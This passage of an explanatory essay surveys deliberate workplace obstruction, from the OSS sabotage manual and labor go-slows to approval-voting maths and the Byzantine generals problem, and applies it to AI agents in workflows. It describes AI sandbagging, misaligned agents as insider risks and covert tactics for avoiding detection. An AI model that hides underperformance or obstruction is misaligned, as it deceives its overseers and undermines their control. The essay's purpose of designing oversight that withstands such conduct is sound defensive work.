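# How organizations absorb deliberate obstruction from within, and what that implies for workflows with AI agents

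## What deliberate obstruction is and why it is hard to recognize

Deliberate obstruction occurs when a member of an organization hinders its work on purpose while appearing to do their job. For example, an approver in a licensing office, who must sign every application before a license is issued, asks for one more review of every file. Each request is reasonable on its own, because the office's rules permit it and another review sometimes finds a mistake. But she thinks the licensing program should never have started, and she requests the reviews to slow it down. Her colleagues can see the files piling up, but they think she is just being careful.

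Researchers in public administration, psychology, economics and law have studied deliberate obstruction under several names, including sabotage, guerrilla government and counterproductive work behavior. Much of their work is about who obstructs and why. A different question is which ways of organizing work still function when someone obstructs it. Organizations that assign steps of their work to AI systems face this question too, because an AI system can also hinder the work it appears to be doing.

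### Obstruction, error, laziness, refusal and destruction

These kinds of conduct differ in whether the person means to hinder the work and whether they hide it. For the approver, they differ as follows.

| Conduct | Means to hinder the work? | Hides it? | In the licensing office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | No | No | She misreads a rule and returns a sound file |
| Laziness | No | Often hides the idleness | She leaves files unread because they bore her |
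| Open refusal | Yes, at least her own part of it | No | She tells her manager that she will not sign, and why |
| Destruction | Yes | May hide who did it, but the damage shows | She deletes the files |
| Obstruction | Yes | Yes | She asks for one more review of every file |

Deliberate obstruction differs from error only in intent. The psychologist Paul Spector, in *What Is Counterproductive Work Behavior?*, gives the example of Bob, an employee who mixes up two orders on purpose the day after his boss insults him. Spector calls this production deviance. An honest employee could have made the same mix-up by accident, and the customers would have received the same wrong goods.

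Laziness is harder to separate from deliberate obstruction. Schuster, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2021), in *Exit, Voice, and Sabotage*, draw on an older distinction between "dissent shirking", where people do not work because they oppose a policy, and sabotage proper, where they produce something harmful. They count both as sabotage, since a policy can fail simply because nobody carries it out. An idle approver and a hostile one may leave the same requests unapproved. Closer supervision or lighter work may change the idle approver's behavior, but the hostile one will look for another way to slow the program.

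Researchers disagree about what counts as sabotage. Spector limits the term to damage to property or reputation. *Sabotage! Survey Evidence on When it is Acceptable* (Charness and Levine, 2004) extends it to any illegal rule-breaking that the employee believes harms the intended victim, and treats lawful slowdowns as a borderline case. Obstruction fits neither definition, because it includes lawful slowdowns but excludes wrecking machines.

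### Four forms

The approver delays work by adding steps, waiting for answers she does not need, and letting deadlines approach. Groups can do this too. In a "work to rule", as Charness and Levine describe it, employees slow the work by following every conceivable regulation and company policy. The law review article *Uncivil Obedience* examines the broader tactic of disrupting a legal regime by following its formal rules in an exaggerated or literal way. This kind of delay looks like diligence, so a manager who objects to it seems to be asking for carelessness.

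Someone can also do the work on time but do it badly. This lowered quality usually passes for incompetence. When the person could do better and says nothing about holding back, the conduct is covert underperformance, which AI researchers often call sandbagging. In *Normal and Derailing Personality Predictors of Counterproductive Work Behaviors*, Boudreaux, Muller and colleagues (2026) used a standard questionnaire to ask American workers how often they "intentionally do slow or sloppy work". A person can also lower quality by omission. One covert method that Schuster and colleagues take from earlier research on civil servants is leaving a superior's mistake uncorrected and letting the superior fail. Such omissions leave little trace, and Charness and Levine found that survey respondents thought retaliation by omission more acceptable than retaliation by a positive act.

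Misdirected effort looks different, since the person may be visibly busy. The approver might spend a month on a new filing scheme while urgent applications wait, or answer a narrower question than the one her manager asked. An observer may take this for enthusiasm or poor judgment. Writing in the online legal review journal Jotwell, the legal scholar Michael Herz lists putting the wrong tasks first and deliberately failing to understand among the quiet forms of resistance open to officials.

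Finally, a member can block a decision by withholding a vote or signature, disputing the group's authority to decide, or reopening a settled question. Unlike delay, which makes the work late, blocking stops it until someone finds a way around the block. The member can appeal to principle or caution, sometimes sincerely.

### Why an observer sees the effect and not the intent

All four forms are hard to tell from ordinary failings. Files go missing and meetings overrun even in organizations where everyone means well. The Office of Strategic Services' *Simple Sabotage Field Manual* (1944), a US guide for ordinary citizens in enemy-held countries, advised them to learn which faulty decisions were normal in their kind of work and to enlarge that "margin for error". Spector, looking from the manager's side, notes that people put the damage down to bad luck or a defective machine.

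A manager who looks for saboteurs by their methods can just as easily end up suspecting many conscientious colleagues. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to (Inadvertently) Sabotage Your Organization* observes that people today do much of what the wartime manual recommended in good faith, because managers think it is good practice to bring important decisions to large, diverse groups and to document discussions carefully.

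Honest caution can look the same as obstruction. Suppose an agency has 100 approvers. Two of them obstruct by returning six files in ten, and ten others are honest but so cautious that they return just as many. A manager who lists the approvers with the highest return rates gets twelve names, ten of them innocent. Counting more files would measure those rates more exactly but would not show the reasons for them. The manager would do better to check whether the returned files had faults, or whether an approver returns files from one program and approves the rest. These checks can also fail, because an honest approver may be wrong about what counts as a fault, and an obstructer may return files from every program at the same rate.

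Researchers face the same difficulty, and many address it by asking people about themselves. Boudreaux and colleagues recruited 762 adults online and had them rate how often they engaged in 11 kinds of counterproductive behavior. Self-reports can capture intent directly, but only as far as people know their own motives and will admit to them. The study also uses a broad definition of such behavior, which covers both actions that harm the organization or its employees and actions intended to harm them.

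Because intent is hard to prove, people designing an organization have reason to prefer arrangements that work without proof of it. A second approver who can take over a late file helps whether the first one is hostile, ill or merely slow. Intent still matters, because a hostile approver adapts. A time limit on reviews speeds up an approver who is merely slow, but a hostile one may respond by approving bad files.

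### What it means to absorb obstruction

The idea of absorption comes from work on organizational resilience. ISO (2017), the international standards body, describes resilience as a company's ability to absorb and adapt to unpredictability while continuing to meet its objectives. The US Department of Energy's *Resilience* definition includes recovery from deliberate attacks as well as from accidents and natural events. An organization absorbs obstruction by one of its members if its output stays acceptable, the loss stays within one part of the organization, and normal work resumes.

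An organization can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. If the licensing staff work every weekend to clear the approver's pile, licenses go out on time, but the loss has spread to the whole office. If the manager abolishes review altogether, the pile disappears, but nobody knows whether the licenses are sound. Unlike a storm, a colleague's obstruction doesn't pass by itself, so normal work returns only when someone moves the files, changes the approver's powers or settles the quarrel behind the reviews. None of the conditions requires anyone to identify the culprit.

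Absorbing obstruction is not always desirable. The obstructing member may be right, and an organization that absorbed all resistance would carry out a harmful policy as efficiently as a good one. Schuster and colleagues studied Brazilian federal employees under President Michel Temer, whose government they regard as a plausible case of leaders acting against the public interest. They argue that covert resistance to such leaders can be constructive, but grant that officials may mistake an ordinary conflict of values for wrongdoing, and that they can damage the public interest by putting their own preferences above those of an elected government.

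Open refusal avoids part of this dilemma. When someone openly declines a task, others can change the order, explain it, give the task to someone else or discipline the person. When someone obstructs in secret, others see only the result, such as a late file. Herz's review lists the conditions under which the legal scholar Jennifer Nou considers open defiance by civil servants legitimate. Superiors must have stopped listening to expertise from below, and the official must have tried any internal channels that might work. The official must also follow professional norms, accept the legal consequences, and be responding to a clear violation of a value such as legality.

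American law protects a narrower class of refusals. Gotbaum and O'Keefe (2026), in *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders?*, explain that the Follow the Rules Act of 2017 forbids agencies to punish federal employees for refusing an order that would break the law. Bodies such as the Merit Systems Protection Board, not the employee, make the final decision on whether the order was unlawful. The act does not protect employees who merely disagree with a policy, so officials who object to a lawful policy have some reason to hide their resistance. Cox (2025), in *Leading with dissent*, suggests that leaders can reduce this risk by encouraging dissent and listening to it, and that dissent may also protect an organization from poor policy and leadership. Organizations therefore have reason to keep covert obstruction from doing harm while making it easy for people to object openly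 and hard for leaders to ignore them.

### How the arrangement of work changes the damage

How much harm one person can do depends heavily on where that person stands in the flow of work. Suppose a restaurant kitchen receives orders for 80 dishes an evening and has four cooks, each able to prepare 25. If each cook makes whole dishes, the cooks work in parallel. When one quietly drops to 8 dishes, the other three can still make 75, so the kitchen can make 83 and fill every order. If each dish instead passes through all four cooks, for grilling, sauce, garnish and plating, the steps are in series. Every step must succeed, and the slowest sets the pace. If the four steps take equally long, a cook who does only one of them can handle 100 dishes an evening. The slow cook, at the same reduced speed as before, handles 32, so the kitchen serves only 32 dishes however fast the other three work.

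The parallel kitchen survives because it has redundancy, meaning more people, machines or checks than the work needs when all goes well. Slack, a related idea, is spare time, staff or stock that lets work continue when one part fails, such as a pot of sauce made that morning. How much slack helps depends on coupling. In a tightly coupled process, trouble at one step reaches the next before anyone can step in. A kitchen that serves soufflés is tightly coupled because a soufflé can't wait twenty minutes for a missing cook the way a stew can. Redundancy doesn't help when all the backups depend on something that fails. Four grills on one gas line all go cold together, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

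Parallel work protects the kitchen much better from a slow cook than from one who oversalts the food. If a cook oversalts, all 80 dishes still reach the tables, including the inedible ones, unless somebody tastes them first. The owner could guard against this by having the head chef taste every plate before it leaves. But a mandatory check like this creates a blocking point, a step at which one member alone can stop the work, and a head chef with a grudge can then do what the licensing official does.

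### AI agents as members

An embedded AI agent is an AI system that carries out steps of an organization's work with tools and some freedom of action. It might read license applications, query a database and draft decisions. In a multi-agent system, several agents divide a task and pass work or messages to one another. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) that government agencies should treat these systems as they treat human insiders, because they hold authorized access and can use it to cause harm.

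An agent can hinder work because it makes mistakes, because its instructions conflict, because someone has tampered with its training or the documents it reads, or because it pursues an aim that nobody gave it. Pistillo and colleagues caution that misbehavior in adversarial tests does not show that a model will behave the same way in use, though they note occasional anomalies there as well. Their claim that the risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the human risk fits access and possible damage better than it fits causes. Whether an agent persistently steers toward an outcome its operators did not choose, and whether its output conceals this, matters more for a workflow than whether the agent intends anything, which philosophers can dispute. Copies of one model may also share a defect, so ten agents checking one another can all fail in the same way.

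### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Few sources show both the intent behind obstruction and its effect on output. Sabotage manuals state the intent and describe methods in detail, but they do not measure the damage. Surveys can cover motives, but the one by Schuster and colleagues cannot establish how common obstruction is, because 15 percent of the 26,616 Brazilian officials invited responded, and the questions about sabotage were about what they would do in a hypothetical case.

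In experiments, researchers can plant an uncooperative member, so they know the obstruction is deliberate and can measure the lost output against a group without one, but the task is small and artificial. Performance records come from real work but usually don't reliably show who was obstructing. Parliaments have long public records of what happens when rules let one member block, although much of that obstruction is open. Organizations that run dangerous technology have practical experience with redundancy and slack, gained largely from accidents. Researchers can use formal theory to calculate exactly how many bad members a structure tolerates, provided the theory's assumptions about those members hold.

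Researchers can run the same team of AI agents many times, with and without a faulty member, which is impossible with an office of people. They can then use tests in realistic settings and incidents in use to judge which faults deserve attention, but results for one model may not hold for its successor. Findings about human motives, such as fear of dismissal or devotion to public service, are the least likely to carry over to AI agents. Calculations of the delay when work must wait for a single approver apply whether that approver is a person or an agent.

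## What sabotage manuals advised and what is known of their effect

The best-known instructions for obstructing an organization from inside are in the *Simple Sabotage Field Manual*. The Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime forerunner of the CIA, issued it on January 17, 1944, over the signature of its director, William J. Donovan. The advice was meant for ordinary citizens, but the manual itself was for OSS staff, as a basis for training. Under the instructions on its opening page, staff were to keep it out of unauthorized hands, put suggestions for different kinds of target into separate leaflets, and use radio only in local and special cases. According to the CIA's *The Art of Simple Sabotage* (2019), Donovan released selected parts to citizens of enemy states through pamphlets, targeted broadcasts and personal contact. The full text stayed secret for much longer. The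 CIA's copy has a typed note, dated April 2, 2008, telling readers they may consider the manual declassified.

Most of the manual is about physical damage, such as sand in lubricating oil or nails under tires. The OSS called sabotage "simple" if anyone could commit it with everyday objects and without belonging to an organized group. One kind consisted of making bad decisions and being uncooperative, which required no tools. A section near the end applies this to organizations, with separate lists for meetings, managers, office workers and other employees.

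### Eight ways to hold up a meeting

The list for "organizations and conferences" has eight items. Each fits mainly under one of the four forms of obstruction, though the forms overlap, since a quarrel over wording also takes time.

| Advice to the saboteur | Main form | What it exploits | What colleagues see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insist on official channels and allow no shortcuts | Delay | Lines of authority | Respect for procedure |
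| Make long, frequent speeches with anecdotes and patriotic remarks | Delay | Every member's right to speak | Enthusiasm |
| Refer matters to committees, never of fewer than five people | Delay | The power to delegate study | Thoroughness |
| Raise irrelevant issues | Misdirected effort | An open agenda | A wandering mind |
| Haggle over the wording of messages, minutes and resolutions | Misdirected effort | The need for an exact text | Precision |
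| Go back to the last meeting's decision and question it | Blocking | The freedom to correct mistakes | Second thoughts |
| Urge everyone to be reasonable and avoid haste | Delay | Fear of embarrassment | Prudence |
| Ask whether the group has the authority to decide | Blocking | Limits on jurisdiction | Respect for superiors |

A member needs no rank to do any of this, but most of the items work only if others go along. A saboteur can propose a committee, but somebody has to agree to set it up, and the chair may refuse a request to reopen a decision. How much harm one member can do therefore depends on the rules of the meeting. One person can stop a decision if any member can force a referral or a fresh vote, but can do little more than use up time if a majority must agree.

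The saboteur is fairly safe because each request has a respectable purpose. To help people avoid detection, the OSS also advised them to prefer acts that many others could have committed, and to commit acts that point to themselves only rarely and with a plausible excuse. The suggested excuses included stupidity, ignorance, over-caution and fear of being suspected of sabotage. That last excuse becomes more believable the harder an employer hunts for saboteurs.

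### What managers and employees could do

Managers have powers that committee members lack, so the list for managers goes further. They could demand written orders and then start a long correspondence about what the orders meant, exploiting an organization's ordinary need for a record. They could delay delivering the finished part of an order until the rest was ready. They could wait to reorder materials until stocks had almost run out, so that the slightest delay would shut the plant. An accountant might see this as an effort to save money. They could also require three people to approve what one could approve, which adds two points where even an approver who isn't a saboteur can hold up the work.

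Other items misdirect effort or lower quality. The manager assigns unimportant jobs first and gives the important ones to inefficient workers. New workers get incomplete or misleading training. Promotions go to people who don't deserve them, while good workers face unjust complaints. This exploits the discretion managers need to judge people, so an outsider sees only a poor judge of talent. One item both misdirects effort and lowers quality. The manager sends back unimportant products for tiny flaws but approves defective parts whose flaws are invisible to the naked eye, and may even gain a reputation for high standards.

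Office workers and other employees had smaller opportunities for sabotage. They could misfile essential documents, confuse similar names, make one carbon copy too few, use a light hammer where the job needed a heavy one, or measure everything twice as often as necessary. The OSS acknowledged that a single saboteur would have a limited effect and might become discouraged, so it hoped for thousands of people acting separately. An organization with one such member faces a much milder problem than the one the OSS wanted to create, unless that member is in a position to block other people's work.

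### The older labor tradition

Labor activists had been recommending slow and poor work for decades. In *Sabotage*, the French activist Émile Pouget traces the French practice to the Scottish "go canny", meaning go slow. The General Confederation of Labor, the French union federation, endorsed sabotage at its Toulouse congress in 1897. Supporters defended it in commercial terms. According to an English pamphlet of 1895 that Pouget quotes, an employer who pays low wages cannot expect the best work, just as a buyer with $1.50 cannot expect a two-dollar hat.

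In *Sabotage*, the American labor organizer Elizabeth Gurley Flynn (1917) defined sabotage as the withdrawal of efficiency. Workers could do this by reducing the quantity of production, spoiling its quality or giving poor service. The first two match delay and lowered quality. Her examples of poor service include a waiter who tells a customer that the lobster salad is made from six weeks of leftovers. The waiter's candor hurts the employer's business, but it is not obstruction in the sense used here.

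In *The Engineers and the Price System*, the economist Thorstein Veblen took the phrase "conscientious withdrawal of efficiency" from the Industrial Workers of the World, the radical union whose press published Flynn's pamphlet. He thought it captured the ordinary meaning of sabotage better than the violence Americans often associated with the word, though it did not cover everything. An essay from Verso Books points out that Veblen also applied the term to manufacturers who restrict and delay production as a business strategy.

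The labor writers and the OSS recommended similar acts for different purposes. A union's go-slow usually comes with a demand, so the employer can end it by bargaining. Flynn calls sabotage "an open thing" because the boss soon finds out about it. The saboteur the OSS had in mind wanted nothing a manager could grant and hoped to go unnoticed, so an organization facing that kind of obstruction has to limit the damage.

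The unions also understood that obstructers adapt. A committee at the Toulouse congress observed that employers in many industries had switched from daily wages to piece rates, mainly because of go-slows. Workers paid by the piece would lose wages by working slowly, so the committee recommended that they lower the quality of their work instead. A manager who measures only how much people produce may also lead obstructers to lower quality rather than slow down.

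### Why following every rule stops the work

In 1905, Italian railway workers, who could not legally strike, delayed traffic by working to rule. That March, the newspaper column *Trades and Labour* reported that the 13-mile journey from Rome to Frascati was taking seven hours. Ben Williams's *Sabotage* (1911) describes a similar case on the Austrian state railways, where staff took no risks and obeyed the traffic laws to the letter until rolling stock congested the lines.

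Reporters in Italy described how this worked. Ticket clerks insisted on the exact fare and closed their windows five minutes before departure, as the rules required. One engine driver refused to leave with the steam gauge at 4 because the regulations required 5, although drivers normally left at lower pressure and let it rise on the way. When a deputy stationmaster objected that arranging the cars in regulation order would take a whole day, the conductor replied that he would bear all the responsibility once the train was moving.

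Flynn explains that nobody can follow the railway's whole rule book and still keep to its timetable. She thought companies kept impossible rules so that after an accident they could blame an employee who had broken one. A less cynical explanation may be that people often add rules one at a time, after something has gone wrong, and nobody adds up how long they all take. Suppose a crew has 15 minutes before departure and 30 checks to make, each taking four minutes. Making them all would take two hours, so an experienced crew makes only the three that matter most that day, and the train leaves on time.

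Written rules are also incomplete because nobody can foresee every situation, so organizations depend on members to fill the gaps and decide which steps they can safely skip. In a work-to-rule, members stop exercising that judgment. Managers find this hard to punish, since they would have to order people to break the rules and then answer for the result. On a railway, tight coupling makes delays spread, because a train standing at the platform keeps the next one waiting outside the station.

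Work-to-rule takes more skill than it seems. At an international congress of transport workers in Milan in 1906, an Austrian delegate estimated that at most ten officials in a hundred knew the regulations. He added that the staff had to defend themselves against contrary orders every quarter of an hour. An AI agent with the whole rulebook in front of it would not be held back by ignorance of the rules. An organization can protect itself by cutting the rules down to what people can follow and naming someone who may waive the rest. But that person could also obstruct, by waiving the checks that matter.

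### What the documents prove

A manual is good evidence of what its writers wanted people to do, but not of how many people did it or how much it harmed the enemy. The OSS asserted that simple sabotage was already happening throughout Europe but gave no figures. It also told its staff that statements praising the effectiveness of sabotage "can be contrived" for radio and the underground press, to encourage people who felt alone. Wartime reports of success therefore need independent support. In its history of the OSS, the National Park Service credits impressive results to the agency's spies and radio operators and to the saboteurs and guerrilla leaders in its special units, but those results are not evidence about the effect of clerks who misfiled documents.

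No one seems to have measured the manual's own effect on output, and doing so would be hard. The OSS believed that nobody could closely control citizen-saboteurs, so it had no reliable way to count their acts. A successful act also looked like an accident, so the factory would have recorded it as one. Comparing output before and after January 1944 would not isolate the manual's effect, because bombing and invasion disrupted production in the same period.

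Figures for lost output in occupied Europe, or among forced workers in Germany, are also hard to interpret because they combine losses from sabotage with losses from other causes. Suppose that forced workers in a factory make 60 parts for every 100 that well-fed volunteers made before the war. Hunger, missing materials, poor training and deliberate slowness could all contribute to the loss. If output rises to 80 when rations improve, food probably explains about half the loss, though better treatment may also have made the workers less hostile. The other half could still come from sabotage, shortages or inexperience. The OSS itself suggested weakness from undernourishment as an excuse, so a saboteur and a starving colleague might give a supervisor the same explanation. Coercion also makes intent harder to judge, because a forced worker who slows down only to save strength can reduce output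 as much as one who wants to hinder the factory.

The labor writers do report results, but they were advocates and their evidence is anecdotal. Both Pouget and Flynn describe Scottish dockers who lost a strike in 1889 and then copied the clumsy work of the men who had replaced them. Pouget writes that the union secretary proposed this in a speech and the contractors gave in after a few days, while Flynn writes that the union sent a circular to every docker in Scotland and won after a few months. Something like this probably happened, but neither writer says how much less cargo the dockers moved. Flynn also describes French railway workers who demoralized the whole system within three days by obeying the rulebook. Her details, including clerks who refused to give change, are so close to the Italian reports that she may have moved the story to France.

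Both writers also had reason to leave out failures. Flynn thought it almost useless to argue about whether sabotage was effective, because workers had used it for generations. Its long use shows only that workers got something out of it. One silk worker in Paterson, New Jersey, admitted to slipping the belt off a machine whenever the employer refused a half-day off, which got the worker the half-day however little the mill lost. Studies of modern labor disputes, in which researchers could measure output or defects, give firmer evidence of the damage.

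### The same conduct in good faith

Modern interest in the manual comes largely from readers who recognize their own workplaces in it. The MIT Sloan Management Review article reports that managers usually laugh at the list, because they have seen the same things in their companies, and then become serious. The article's main example is Lego, which was close to bankruptcy by 2004, and it attributes this to self-inflicted wounds. Lego's new chief executive brought in a psychoanalyst to train managers to notice the emotions behind their arguments. A company can harm itself without a saboteur, but the article does not show that committees or long speeches caused Lego's losses.

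A 2024 essay in the Texas National Security Review, *How World War II Bureaucratic Sabotage Endures in the Defense Department*, matches the manual's tactics one by one to ordinary practice in the US government. Its examples include a five-minute software request that takes weeks because several departments must approve it, and a 63-field form for employees who want to try generative AI on public information. The writer, who has worked as an official in several agencies, largely blames leaders, who demand the signatures and meetings but escape the burden as they rise in rank. The essay argues from experience and does not measure the time lost, but it cites a 2017 survey in which 71 percent of managers called meetings unproductive and inefficient. If unproductive meetings are that common, one more is weak evidence of deliberate obstruction.

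No single behavior in the manual identifies a saboteur, though a combination might reveal slightly more. An honest perfectionist would be strict about important parts too, while the OSS wanted managers to be strict about trivial products and lenient about hidden defects. But a badly trained inspector could show the same pattern, and a careful saboteur could avoid it.

Most of the remedies in the essay work without anyone having to diagnose the cause of the obstruction. A proposal takes effect on a set date unless someone presents evidence against it. Anyone who wants to reopen a decision must first give a reason. A designated person settles disputes over wording, and a committee that makes no progress loses its mandate.

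These rules also restrict honest critics, a drawback to which the essay gives little weight. A proposal that passes by default will pass even if the only person who noticed a serious flaw was too busy to document it before the deadline. The essay does recommend lighter approval for using AI to translate public information than for using it in hiring or to flag fraud. An organization could apply the same distinction to defaults, letting easily reversible decisions go ahead unless someone objects and requiring explicit approval where a mistake would be expensive or permanent.

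## Formal theory: which decision structures survive one bad member

The OSS advised managers who wanted to slow their own organization that they should require three approvals where one would do. A short calculation shows how much harm such a rule does, with and without a saboteur. Suppose five reviewers each read every proposal. Each approves a good proposal with probability 0.95 and a bad one with probability 0.05, and their mistakes are independent.

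Suppose five members each independently approve a good proposal 95 percent of the time. If all five must approve, the proposal passes with probability 0.95⁵, or 77 percent, so the group rejects almost a quarter of good proposals even when nobody is obstructing. If one member always rejects, nothing passes. Some parliaments and councils give every member this veto.

Under majority rule, a proposal needs three of five approvals. A good proposal gets all five 77.4 percent of the time, exactly four 20.4 percent of the time (5 × 0.95⁴ × 0.05, since any of the five reviewers may err), and exactly three 2.1 percent of the time (10 × 0.95³ × 0.05², since there are ten possible pairs of dissenters). It therefore passes 99.9 percent of the time. If one member always rejects, three of the other four must approve, which happens 98.6 percent of the time (0.95⁴ + 4 × 0.95³ × 0.05).

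An obstructer can also do harm by approving bad work. Five honest reviewers deciding by majority approve a bad proposal 0.1 percent of the time. If one reviewer instead approves everything, a bad proposal needs only two mistaken approvals from the other four, and it passes 1.4 percent of the time. When any single approval is enough, a member who approves everything lets every bad proposal through, while one who always rejects has little effect.

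| Approvals required | Five honest reviewers: good / bad proposals passed | One always rejects: good / bad | One always approves: good / bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 77.4% / 0.00003% | 0% / 0% | 81.5% / 0.0006% |
| 4 of 5 | 97.7% / 0.003% | 81.5% / 0.0006% | 98.6% / 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.9% / 0.1% | 98.6% / 0.05% | 99.95% / 1.4% |
| 1 of 5 | almost 100% / 22.6% | almost 100% / 18.5% | 100% / 100% |

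With n reviewers and k required approvals, it takes n − k + 1 constant rejecters to block every proposal and k constant approvers to pass every proposal. If three of five reviewers must approve, both numbers are three, so two bad members can't control the decision. But two constant rejecters cut the share of good proposals that pass to 85.7 percent, and two constant approvers raise the share of bad proposals that pass to 14.3 percent.

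An obstructer who rejected everything would soon attract attention, but one who rejects 20 percent of good proposals, where an honest colleague rejects 5 percent, might only seem strict. If all five members must approve, the obstructer lowers the share of good proposals that pass from 77 to 65 percent. Under majority rule, the share falls only from 99.9 to 99.7 percent, and nobody has to work out whether the member is sincere.

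### Wrong rejections and wrong approvals

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz developed the theory behind these figures for honest people who make mistakes. Their 1985 paper, *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, compared two organizations of two people each. In a "hierarchy", both must approve a project. In a "polyarchy", one approval is enough, and a project that one person rejects goes to the other. If each person approves with probability p, the hierarchy accepts a project with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability p(2 − p). With reviewers like the five above, the hierarchy accepts 90.25 percent of good projects and 0.25 percent of bad ones, while the polyarchy accepts 99.75 percent of good projects and 9.75 percent of bad ones.

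Whether the hierarchy or the polyarchy does better depends on how much a bad project loses relative to what a good one earns. Suppose 50 good projects and 50 bad ones come in, and each good project earns $1,000. If each bad one loses $1,000, both organizations make $45,000. If each bad one loses $10,000, the hierarchy makes $43,875 and the polyarchy only $1,125. Sah and Stiglitz show that the choice depends on the projects that one person approves and the other rejects. If those projects make money on average, the organization should accept them, and requiring a second approval lowers its average profit.

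Sah and Stiglitz (1986) later added, in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, that an organization's structure affects which errors people make as well as how those errors combine. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) studied committees of any size and showed that the best number of required approvals rises as the proposals get worse. A simple majority is best when reviewers are as likely to approve a bad proposal as to reject a good one and the average proposal would break even.

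*Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) gives a formula for the best number of approvals to require. For the five reviewers, with good and bad proposals equally common, requiring four approvals is better than requiring three only if the loss from a bad proposal is more than 19 times the gain from a good one. Requiring all five is best only if the loss is more than 6,859 times the gain. Moving from four required approvals to five rejects another fifth of all good proposals, and it keeps out only the rare bad ones that exactly four reviewers have approved by mistake.

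These results all assume that members want the same thing and differ only in judgment. Applying them to an obstructer extends the theory and changes the thresholds considerably. If one of the five approves everything, requiring four approvals becomes better than requiring three as soon as the harm from a bad proposal exceeds the benefit of a good one. If one of them rejects everything, the harm would have to be more than 361 times the benefit. An organization should therefore require more approvals if it is worried about bad work getting through, and fewer if it is worried about blockage. If it doesn't know which kind of obstructer it has, it must decide which harm it could bear more easily.

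An organization can also combine the two structures, as Sah and Stiglitz suggest. Suppose four reviewers work in two pairs, and a proposal passes if both members of either pair approve it. With honest reviewers, 99 percent of good proposals and 0.5 percent of bad ones pass, both better than with a single reviewer. If one reviewer rejects everything, that reviewer's pair can't pass any proposals, but 90 percent of good ones still pass through the other pair. If one reviewer approves everything, 5.2 percent of bad proposals pass, about the same as with a single honest reviewer. A right of appeal to a separate panel works similarly, as long as the obstructer does not sit on both panels.

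Government agencies face the same trade-off with much higher stakes. The political scientist Martin Landau argued that duplication, which reformers often treat as waste, can make public administration more reliable. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended Landau's work to cover both kinds of error and applied it to NASA before and after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. For a launch, one error is to fly an unsafe shuttle and the other is to ground a safe one. An extra inspector who can stop the launch makes the first error less likely and the second more likely. An extra official who can authorize the launch alone has the opposite effect. Heimann (1997) studied NASA alongside the Food and Drug Administration, which can approve a harmful drug or hold back a useful one. Advice to "add redundancy" is therefore incomplete until someone says which error the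 addition should prevent.

### When the weakest member sets the result

Much of an organization's work is making things rather than voting on them. In *Group Process and Productivity* (1972), the psychologist Ivan Steiner classified group tasks by how members' contributions combine. In an additive task, such as pulling a rope, the contributions add up. In a disjunctive task, such as solving a puzzle, the group succeeds if one member finds the answer and the others adopt it. In a conjunctive task, such as climbing a mountain roped together, the group can go no faster than its slowest member.

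A rope-pulling team of ten equally strong people loses about a tenth of its force when one member stops pulling. If one of ten climbers roped together stops climbing, nobody reaches the top. In a group of ten people solving a puzzle, suppose each member independently has an even chance of finding the answer. If one stops trying, the chance that at least one member finds it falls only from 99.9 to 99.8 percent. But the group must also recognize the correct answer, so an obstructer who argues persuasively for a wrong one can do more harm there than one who says nothing.

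Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the seal that failed on Challenger, models production in which a mistake at one step can destroy the value of all the others. In a simple version, each worker performs one step, and a single failed step makes the product worthless. If ten workers each succeed 99 percent of the time, 90 percent of the products are good (0.99¹⁰). If one of them starts doing only half the steps well, the figure drops to 46 percent. The other nine can't make up the difference by working harder, because their own steps are already nearly perfect.

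Kremer used the model to explain why firms tend to group workers of similar skill. It also implies that an obstructive worker does more damage in a better team. In a team whose members each succeed only 80 percent of the time, 11 percent of products are good, and the same half-hearted worker lowers that to 7 percent. This worker therefore ruins 4 products in 100 in the mediocre team and about 45 in the excellent one. A good team can protect itself by having a colleague check the step and redo it when it has failed. If the colleague notices every failure and redoes the work with 99 percent success, the share of good products returns to 91 percent. This adds a second attempt in parallel at one step of a process that otherwise runs in series.

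### Why three generals cannot cope with one traitor

In the approval example, each reviewer casts one vote and everyone sees the same total. An obstructer who talks to colleagues privately can tell them different things. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, in which a component may behave in any way, including sending conflicting messages to different partners. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals who surround a city and can communicate only by messenger.

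In the story, a commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. A successful procedure must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order the commander gave.

Suppose there are a commander and two lieutenants, Anna and Ben. The commander tells Anna to attack. Ben tells Anna that he received an order to retreat. Anna can explain this in two ways:

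- The commander is loyal and told both of them to attack, and Ben is lying.
- The commander is a traitor who told Anna to attack and Ben to retreat, and Ben is reporting truthfully.

Anna hears the same words in both cases. In the first, the commander is loyal, so she must attack. She can't tell the second case from the first, so she must attack there too. By the same reasoning, Ben, who has heard an order to retreat, must retreat whatever Anna tells him. If the commander is the traitor, Anna attacks while Ben retreats, and the procedure fails. More rounds of discussion don't help, because a traitor can maintain the same lie in every round.

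Lamport and colleagues used this case to prove that coping with f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals. Suppose six generals had a procedure that worked with two traitors. Three generals could use it by each playing two of the six parts. A single traitor would control only two parts, so the procedure would still work. But three generals can't cope with one traitor, so six can't cope with two. The same argument rules out nine generals with three traitors, and so on.

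Four generals can cope with one traitor. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what order he received, and each then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant lies, each of the other two still has two true copies, which outvote the false one. If the commander is the traitor and sends three different orders, the lieutenants exchange them and all end up with the same three. They find no majority, so they all follow the same default order, to retreat, though it may not be the best plan.

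Lamport and colleagues proved that the same limit holds even if the lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of one another. The number of messages also grows quickly. The last round of relaying alone takes 6 messages with four generals and one traitor, 120 with seven generals and two traitors, and 3,024 with ten generals and three traitors. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that teams of language models often exceed the one-third limit, but they measured correct answers to ten chosen questions per task, whereas the theorem is about guaranteed agreement.

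### What signatures and a trusted counter change

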